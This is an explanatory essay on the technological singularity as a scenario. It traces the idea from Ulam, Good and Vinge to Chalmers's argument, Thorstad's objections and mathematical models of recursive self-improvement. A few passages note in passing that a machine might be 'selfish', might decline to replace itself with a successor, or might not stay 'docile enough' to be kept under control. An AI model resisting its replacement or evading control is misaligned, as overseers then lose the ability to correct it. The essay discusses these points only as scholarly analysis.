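# The Technological Singularity as a Scenario: Thinking Machines, Enhanced Humans, and How a Scenario Differs from a Forecast

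## What the singularity scenario says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or foresee. There are two main accounts of how it might begin. In one account, engineers build a machine that does intellectual work as well as a person can, the machine helps design its successors, and those successors soon far surpass any human designer. In the other, people use implants, drugs, genetic changes or a direct link between brain and computer to raise their abilities past present human limits, and some become cyborgs, organisms with artificial parts built into their functioning. Raising human intellect in these ways is called intelligence amplification.

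Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The exact thresholds are partly a matter of choice. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets a lower bar for human-level AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. He suggests defining superintelligence as a system at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

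The singularity is primarily a scenario, a coherent account of what could follow from stated conditions, with no claim that those conditions will hold. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date and a probability, that can be checked against events. Most of the people who developed the singularity scenario also made forecasts, often in the same essay, so telling the two apart takes some care.

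### The history of the idea

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend. Von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and of the theory of computing, had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation they had about how technology and human life were changing at an ever greater pace. The trend seemed to point to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

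Much later writing rests on that one sentence, which is weak support. Ulam paraphrased a single conversation from memory and did not record which of the two men supplied the word. In a letter of December 30, 1957 to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his draft of the obituary as "written in haste" to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. The surrounding passage follows von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science, and it does not concern intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function behaves erratically, coming arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam may have meant it only as a mathematician's figure of speech. Elsewhere in the obituary he borrows another mathematical term, crediting von Neumann with a sort of "analytic continuation" of history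 into the future, after the method for extending a function beyond its original domain.

The idea that machines might overtake people has a separate history. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes a 1951 text in which Alan Turing judged that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, turned this into an argument about machines designing machines.

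Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. Engineers could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive development in science", which he defined in a note as development far faster than any science had seen before. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he would place the hope of an explosion in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to break that ceiling. Both strands of the scenario, thinking machines and enhanced humans, were therefore in print by 1962, along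 with the possibility that one might advance the other.

The better-known version came three years later in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Chalmers and many others quote. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people and could design machines better still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends his quotation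 just before those words, so a reader who knows Good only from Chalmers would think him more carefree than he was.

In current usage, recursive self-improvement means AI systems repeatedly producing better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the case in which each round makes the next one faster or larger, so that progress accelerates sharply. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion if each round yields less than the one before.

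Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the scenario its name. The earliest printed use in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, under *Singularity*, is a column he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also excerpts, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The column compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Vinge also complained in it that anyone who wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

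Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He quoted both Ulam and Good. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the event. Without it, he argued, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In his view, Good had foreseen the runaway growth in machine intelligence but not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

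### Vinge's four routes

Vinge described four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first route involves thinking machines, and the last two involve enhanced humans. The network route involves both, because Vinge counts the users as part of the superhuman entity.

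Vinge took the human routes more seriously than most of his readers have. He argued that intelligence amplification is very likely an easier road to superhumanity than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and building on a working mind is easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He also thought that amplification was already under way, though nobody called it that. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. This example sets a low bar for "amplified", and a reader may fairly doubt that a well-equipped graduate is a step towards the end of the human era. Vinge would reply that every improvement in how people find and share information is in some sense a gain over natural intelligence, and that the gains add up.

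Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a lightly reworded copy of the same paper, suggested projects for amplifying human intelligence, including tournaments for teams of humans and chess programs, software to make committees smarter than their members, and direct links into the brain. He thought the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He had hoped to find that amplification was the safer approach, but admitted that he had not. An early reader had pointed out to him that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to be competitive over millions of years, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one.

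### Kurzweil and the three schools

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and he stood by its predictions in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Both books, subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology* and *When We Merge with AI*, cover thinking machines as well as enhanced humans. His case rests mainly on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress and so follows an exponential curve. He is therefore arguing from a trend, whereas Good and Vinge had reasoned from what a smarter mind could do.

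By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many claims that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). For each school he described a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim."

The school of Accelerating Change, where he placed Kurzweil, holds that people intuitively expect about as much change in the future as they have already lived through, but that technology builds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date the arrival of new technologies, including AI, with fair precision.

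Event Horizon is Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's school, in which the horizon is a limit on prediction. Human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, through AI or through brain-computer interfaces (devices that let a computer read signals from a brain or send signals to it), the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, what comes afterwards is wholly unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being equally intelligent, just as anyone who could predict the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play at its level.

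The third school, Intelligence Explosion, is that of Good and Yudkowsky. It holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Intelligence would then surge to superhuman levels before physical limits stopped it.

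The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The Event Horizon school must object that nobody can foresee what minds above our own will do by then. The Intelligence Explosion school must object that the curve is far too slow, since the minds doing the research would by then be running at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Yudkowsky describes only these two conflicts, but the strong claims of the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools also conflict with each other, because a rapid ascent to the limits of physics is a prediction about a period that the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable.

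Individual authors don't always fit neatly into one school. Vinge's 1993 paper contains all three core claims. Vinge argues from the steady improvement of hardware that superhuman intelligence is near, expects it to create still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale, and concludes that existing models must then fail. These claims are consistent because he extrapolates the hardware trend only until superhuman intelligence arrives. Yudkowsky's complaint that people mash the schools into "Singularity paste" applies to anyone who extends the trend past that point.

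### Infinity as a figure of speech

In mathematics a singularity, in the sense that matters here, is a point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite in finite time. Chalmers gives an example that he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Let computing speed double with every two years of design work, and let the designers be programs that run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total time is

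2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

At the four-year mark, the model contains infinitely many doublings. This result describes the equation rather than the world, and Chalmers grants that known physics rules out continuing such a process forever. An ordinary exponential has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every two years grows enormous but is finite at every date. Vinge's phrase "an exponential runaway" therefore does not describe a singularity in the mathematical sense.

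Chalmers distinguishes a strict sense of the singularity, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from a loose one, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. He settles on a sense between them, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite. Every serious form of the scenario requires only that intelligence go far enough beyond the human level, and quickly enough, that people can no longer follow what is happening.

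### What it means for a machine to think for itself

"Thinking machine" can mean a machine that does intellectual work unaided, one that sets its own goals, or one that is conscious. People who argue about the singularity often have different meanings in mind.

Good's argument depends on machine design being an intellectual activity. Machines can keep designing better machines only if they can do that work well without people supplying the hard parts. A system that has to wait for a human at each difficult step can improve no faster than the human works.

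The hypothesis requires something to direct the machine reliably toward improvement, but a human instruction would be enough. In Good's account, people simply ask the machine for a better design. He answered the objection that machines cannot be motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain partly by pointing out that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated. He did notice that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a superior one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers also lists disinclination among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion. Defining intelligence in terms of preferences does not change the requirement. Muehlhauser (2012) treats intelligence as the efficient optimisation of the world according to an agent's preferences, but this definition does not specify where the preferences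 come from. Whether machines choose their own goals matters a great deal for how a singularity would turn out for people, but much less for whether one could occur.

The founding texts differ on whether consciousness is part of the singularity. Vinge's vocabulary of waking suggests that he thought it was, and he wrote that the singularity might never come if the critiques of the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose are valid. Chalmers treats the two critiques separately. Searle holds that a program could reproduce human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world just as much with or without a mind. Penrose's challenge is more serious for the scenario, because he denies that any computer could match what human brains do. Chalmers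 answers that the machine need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If brains exploit some non-computational physical process, engineers might build devices that exploit it too.

Enhanced people already have goals and consciousness, so the open question for them is whether any implant, drug or gene can improve human intellectual work enough to matter.

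## The argument from human-level machines to superintelligence

Good put his case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences, which makes it hard to see exactly where it could go wrong. Chalmers rewrote it as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they reject:

1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human (soon after, absent defeaters).
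3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

The time scales are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is roughly the sum of the three periods. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

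A defeater, in his sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, and so would a ban on the research or a lack of interest. The definition doesn't include everything that could prevent superintelligence. If it did, the conclusion would amount to "superintelligence will come unless something stops it". For example, if no machine, however clever, can design one much cleverer than itself, the third premise is false, but this limit isn't a defeater.

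### Reaching the human level and getting past it

Chalmers gives two grounds for expecting human-level AI. One is whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular brain's workings in enough detail to behave as that brain would. If the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to emulate it, they will be able to make human-level AI. The other ground is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

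In a commentary on the paper, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may evolve on only a tiny number of planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves will be living on one of them, so the fact that it evolved here is poor evidence that it does so easily. In his 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers accepted enough of this to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role, though he agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is evidence free of this bias. He allowed about three centuries for emulation: one to simulate brain cells and their connections, another for whatever structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but because the premise only requires human-level AI within centuries, it is compatible with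 quite pessimistic estimates.

To get from human-level AI to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or prolong the training. Brain emulation, the technology Chalmers mainly relies on to reach the human level, would not by itself lead beyond it, because past a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than a less exact one. He answers that emulated researchers could run on fast hardware or in large groups, and that studying and modifying them would help people find an extendible method.

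The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough, because this step of the argument only requires a machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He expected later systems to develop new methods.

### The proportionality thesis

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, the step from AI somewhat smarter than people to superintelligence. Good's loop is meant to justify this step. Suppose the first AI that is both beyond the human range and more intelligent than its creator exceeds that creator by a ratio δ. If each machine can in turn build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then a finite number of rounds will reach any given level of intelligence, including superintelligence.

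The argument depends on each machine being able to do this. Chalmers supports this step with the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could then design something 10 per cent more intelligent than anything its designer could have made.

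The arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Let I₀ be the intelligence of the first system and gₙ the proportional gain in round n. After n rounds, intelligence is

Iₙ = I₀ × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ).

With a gain of 10 per cent every round, the level after n rounds is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, which passes a hundredfold in round 49 and keeps growing. Chalmers contrasts this with gains that halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. That series has infinitely many improvements, but together they add only about 21 per cent. Gains can also shrink more slowly, for instance as 10 per cent divided by the round number.

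| Gain in successive rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.59 times the start | 117 times | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | No limit, but very slow |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Levels off at about 1.21 times |

In the gently shrinking case, intelligence takes more than 600 rounds to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. So the claim that intelligence has no upper limit is much weaker than the claim that there will be an explosion. Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for enough rounds, and perhaps only for one kind of AI system.

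The 10 per cent example also doesn't specify how long each round takes. At two years a round, 49 rounds would take 98 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. Chalmers expects the rounds to get shorter because the machines will run on hardware much faster than neurons. A singularity in the strict mathematical sense occurs when a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that, in models built from successive rounds, this happens only if the gains add up without limit and the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total.

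The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. On a logarithmic scale, steady 10 per cent gains become equal small steps. Chalmers concedes that almost any intelligence measure on which his argument works can be rescaled so that the argument fails, and he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions about who is smarter than whom. He also offers a version that does not refer to intelligence. It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about, such as doing science, that rises with the first.

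One of the best tests of the reasoning is a parody that a teacher put to Chalmers at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain would bring diminishing returns anyway. Machine design may well differ from teaching on both points, but that difference needs evidence, because Good's reasoning has the same form as the parody.

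None of the 26 contributions to the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called this "a mild disappointment" and wrote that the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on the thesis.

### Obstacles to an explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by whether they would remove the capacity for an explosion, make it uninteresting, or keep anyone from using it.

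Limits in the space of possible minds would remove the capacity to build smarter machines. Humans might already be near the top, or on a local peak, where no small change would make them smarter. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum, and he points out that designers can leap to a promising region some distance away, whereas evolution has to climb step by step. Humans might also fall just short of the level at which a species can build something smarter than itself. He regards diminishing returns, the halving series above, as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Other critics have raised the difficulty of evaluation, since a machine that can't tell whether its successor is better can't reliably keep improving. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists this difficulty among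 the proposed limits on self-improvement.

An explosion could also happen in a capacity that matters little. Programs might become vastly better at writing programs without getting better at settling scientific questions or making peace. Chalmers leaves open how strongly such capacities are correlated, but suspects that enough of the correlations will hold. A machine need not be good at something itself if it can design another machine that is.

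The remaining cases are the defeaters proper, in which the capacity exists but goes unused. Some are circumstantial, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money, and Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources. Others are motivational, since people may not want to build such machines, governments may forbid them, or the machines may decline to build successors. He thinks motivation is the most likely thing to stop a singularity. But when he raised the idea of prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try it, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power built the machines first.

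### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the most detailed case against the third premise. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may come close to the human level. But he disputes the subsequent growth in intelligence, which in the version he attacks must keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

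Thorstad begins with the evidence for the proportionality thesis, of which there is little. Chalmers had suggested that a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. These criticisms are fair, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted.

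Thorstad gives five arguments against the growth claim, the first of which is that it assumes so much growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so most defenders assume faster growth. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad holds that claims like this start with a low probability and need correspondingly strong evidence.

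Many AI researchers don't share his starting point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that the argument is broadly correct between 41 and 60 per cent, much as in earlier rounds since 2016. But tenfold faster progress is far more modest than machines a thousand times as intelligent as people. Across the survey's questions, the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration.

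The main philosophical reply uses this gap. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* makes a similar division. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but a short burst of self-improvement, large enough to matter for safety, as credible. This reply concedes much to Thorstad about the extreme scenarios but denies that much of practical importance depends on them.

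Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014, because keeping Moore's law going took much more effort. He argues that the problems themselves are harder, so handing them to machines won't remove the difficulty.

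The semiconductor example also shows why this objection isn't decisive. Each doubling took more research effort than the last, yet the doublings continued because that effort grew fast enough. Even as research gets harder, a round may yield as much as before if the researchers have multiplied or improved in the meantime, whereas each round in the halving series yields less. Chip companies had to bring in the extra effort from outside, but in a self-improvement loop the better machines would supply it. Whether they would supply enough is an empirical question, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the picture mixed, with some evidence that the returns to software research could plausibly be high enough.

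The argument depends partly on whether a thousand copies of an AI researcher can do the work of a thousand different researchers. A reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* objected that they can't, because identical copies share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that a laboratory that could copy Ava, an imaginary first-rate engineer, would get an equally good engineer each time, while one that hired from a fixed pool would have to take weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Neither had data on large numbers of copies.

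Thorstad's third reason for doubt is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power plants is an obvious candidate for the slow tenth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where only software improves and the stock of hardware stays fixed. If extra thinking can readily substitute for extra computing power, an explosion looks at least possible. If it can't, an explosion requires conditions so favourable that a constant number of human researchers could have set one off alone, so the objection is much stronger in this case. Even with the bottleneck, research that goes ten times faster would fit many people's idea of a singularity.

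His fourth point is that physical limits end most rapid growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, packing more of them together risks overheating, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Defenders of the hypothesis accept that limits exist but think they are much further away. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but adds that present computers are so far from the ultimate limits that reaching those limits would be reasonably close to a singularity. Both sides can be right, because progress toward distant limits could still be slow if each new way of getting closer takes decades to develop.

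The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

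The problem of scale recurs here because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds. Thorstad's answer is that anyone who prefers another measure should produce one that grows exponentially, and then show that gains on it bring proportionate gains in the ability to design AI. Odds of winning at chess plainly don't meet the second demand.

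Thorstad applies the same test to Bostrom, who calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into it by the difficulty of improving further. Bostrom infers from Moore's law that the difficulty has been falling. Thorstad points out that this inference holds only if effort was constant, but effort rose enormously over the period. He concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis at present, though this doesn't mean it is impossible.

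### Would speed or intelligence explode?

Hutter, an AI theorist, broadly agrees with Chalmers but thinks Chalmers left open what it would mean for intelligence to explode. More computing power certainly gives more speed, but more speed may not give more intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the objections of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who argues that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

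Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If its computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the society accelerate until they can no longer follow it. In the end it may look like random noise to them, as perfectly compressed information does. If the extra computing power goes into more inhabitants instead, no individual becomes smarter, though the society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. No one observes an intelligence explosion in either case, and Hutter asks in what sense one has taken place.

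Speeding up only the minds does make a difference, because they get more time to think between observations. But they also get less new information per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

Hutter then asks whether intelligence has a maximum. It does in noughts and crosses, because a perfect strategy exists. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by exhaustive search is far beyond any practical computer, so players can only get closer to it. Hutter thinks something similar may be true of intelligence in general. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and put it on a scale from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

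Measuring intelligence on a bounded scale appears to rule out an explosion, but changing the scale can always produce an infinity. A chess program with intelligence I = t at time t reaches the maximum of 1 at time 1. If its intelligence is measured by 1/(1 − I) instead, the value goes to infinity at that moment, although the program plays no differently. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but allows that a tiny advantage near the top might decide who survives, as a split second decides a race. The most important question for people is how far below the top they are. Hutter doubts that humans are close to it, but admits that he can't rule it out.

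Chalmers was less troubled by this. He expected some processes to stay at their old speed, so the inhabitants of an accelerating world would have something to compare themselves with. He also thought that enough speed could substitute for much of what people mean by intelligence. A being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be far beyond any human, even if none of its thoughts were deeper than theirs.

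In recent economic models, Hutter's question becomes one about rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assigns separate returns to making AI cheaper to run and to making it more capable, and whether an explosion occurs depends on the smaller of the two. If machines only became faster and more numerous, progress in the model would eventually stall, however quickly efficiency improved at first.

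## The mathematics of machines improving machines

A loop of self-improvement speeds up if better AI adds to research faster than new ideas get harder to find, and fades if it doesn't. Most of the recent models base that comparison on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy.

### From human researchers to AI labour

Jones's idea production function is

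dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number makes progress 2^λ times as fast. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

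If β is positive and the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate of A therefore keeps falling. Steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. If L grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio. When r is 2, every doubling of research effort brings two doublings of technology in the long run.

Now suppose AI systems can do all the research as well as people, and let A measure how efficiently their software uses computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With C as the computing power that runs them, AI labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation and holding C constant gives

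dA/dt = c A^(1+e), where c = δ C^λ and e = λ − β.

The growth rate of A is now c A^e, where e is a parameter, not the base of natural logarithms. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^e. If e is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If β is positive, e is above 0 exactly when r is above 1.

Although r determines whether the model explodes, e determines how fast. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 93 per cent as long. Notation varies between papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + e. His threshold is also 1, but his r in the first case would be 1.5 rather than 2.

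Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but not more intelligent, so the model doesn't describe an explosion of intelligence. He considers it a rough lower bound, since the AI systems could also put some of their effort into making themselves more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill are more worried by the gap between having more AI researchers and having more intelligent ones. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, they remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

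### A worked example

Let A start at 1 and let c be 0.1 a month, so A initially grows at 10 per cent a month. The table shows how many months each successive doubling takes for three values of e.

| e | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | A at month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.86 | 4.14 | 2.93 | 2.07 | Infinite |
| 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | 8.28 | 11.72 | 16.57 | 23.43 | 4 |

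In the first row, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes exactly 20 months. When A starts at 1, the general formula for this total is 1/(c × e), which here gives 1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive the same expression as an upper bound on the blow-up time for any system that improves at least this fast. They also show that growth proportional to A, or slower, can't reach infinity in a finite time if c stays bounded.

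Most of the growth in the explosive case comes at the end. A is only 4 at month 10 and 16 at month 15, but it is 400 at month 19 and 40,000 three days before month 20. Early on, the three cases are hard to tell apart. After five months, A is 1.78, 1.65 or 1.56, so anyone measuring AI progress with an error of about 10 per cent couldn't say with confidence which equation applied.

When e is −0.5, the AI researchers still multiply and A rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. An economist would say that the loop fizzles out, even though A quadruples in 20 months.

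### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In Jones's equation, dA/dt = c A^(1+e), any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. This property matters for the singularity, and Ord asks whether it is true of feedback in general or only results from the choice of equation.

To find out, he replaces the power of A with an arbitrary positive function, dA/dt = f(A). Growing by a small amount dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time A needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting level to infinity. If the integral is finite, the model has a singularity. In the worked example, f(A) is 0.1 A^1.5 and the integral from 1 to infinity is 20, as expected. For exponential growth the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity.

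Some functions lie between the two. If f(A) is A log A, the growth rate rises forever, yet the integral is still infinite. A then grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially, but it remains finite at every date. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because they benefit slightly from each other's work. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the range of such functions is narrow, and Ord concedes that a little duplication of effort would push the system out of it.

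His second argument is a much stronger objection to the infinity. A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next. Real improvement comes in rounds, and the time one round takes is the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date, however strongly the gains grow from one round to the next.

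In the worked example, if e stays at 0.5 but the system improves itself once a month, each time by 0.1 A^1.5, A is about 53 at month 20, when it would become infinite in the continuous version. It passes a million in month 27. Growth is still far faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

For a singularity, then, the rounds must shorten fast enough, as they do in Solomonoff's example, where each takes half as long as the last. Rounds with lengths proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shorten too slowly. If the rounds shorten fast enough, even a fixed gain per round is sufficient. Ord warns against using the doubling time in place of the length of a round, because the doubling time also depends on the size of the gain. It can fall to zero simply because the gains are growing, while each round still takes three months.

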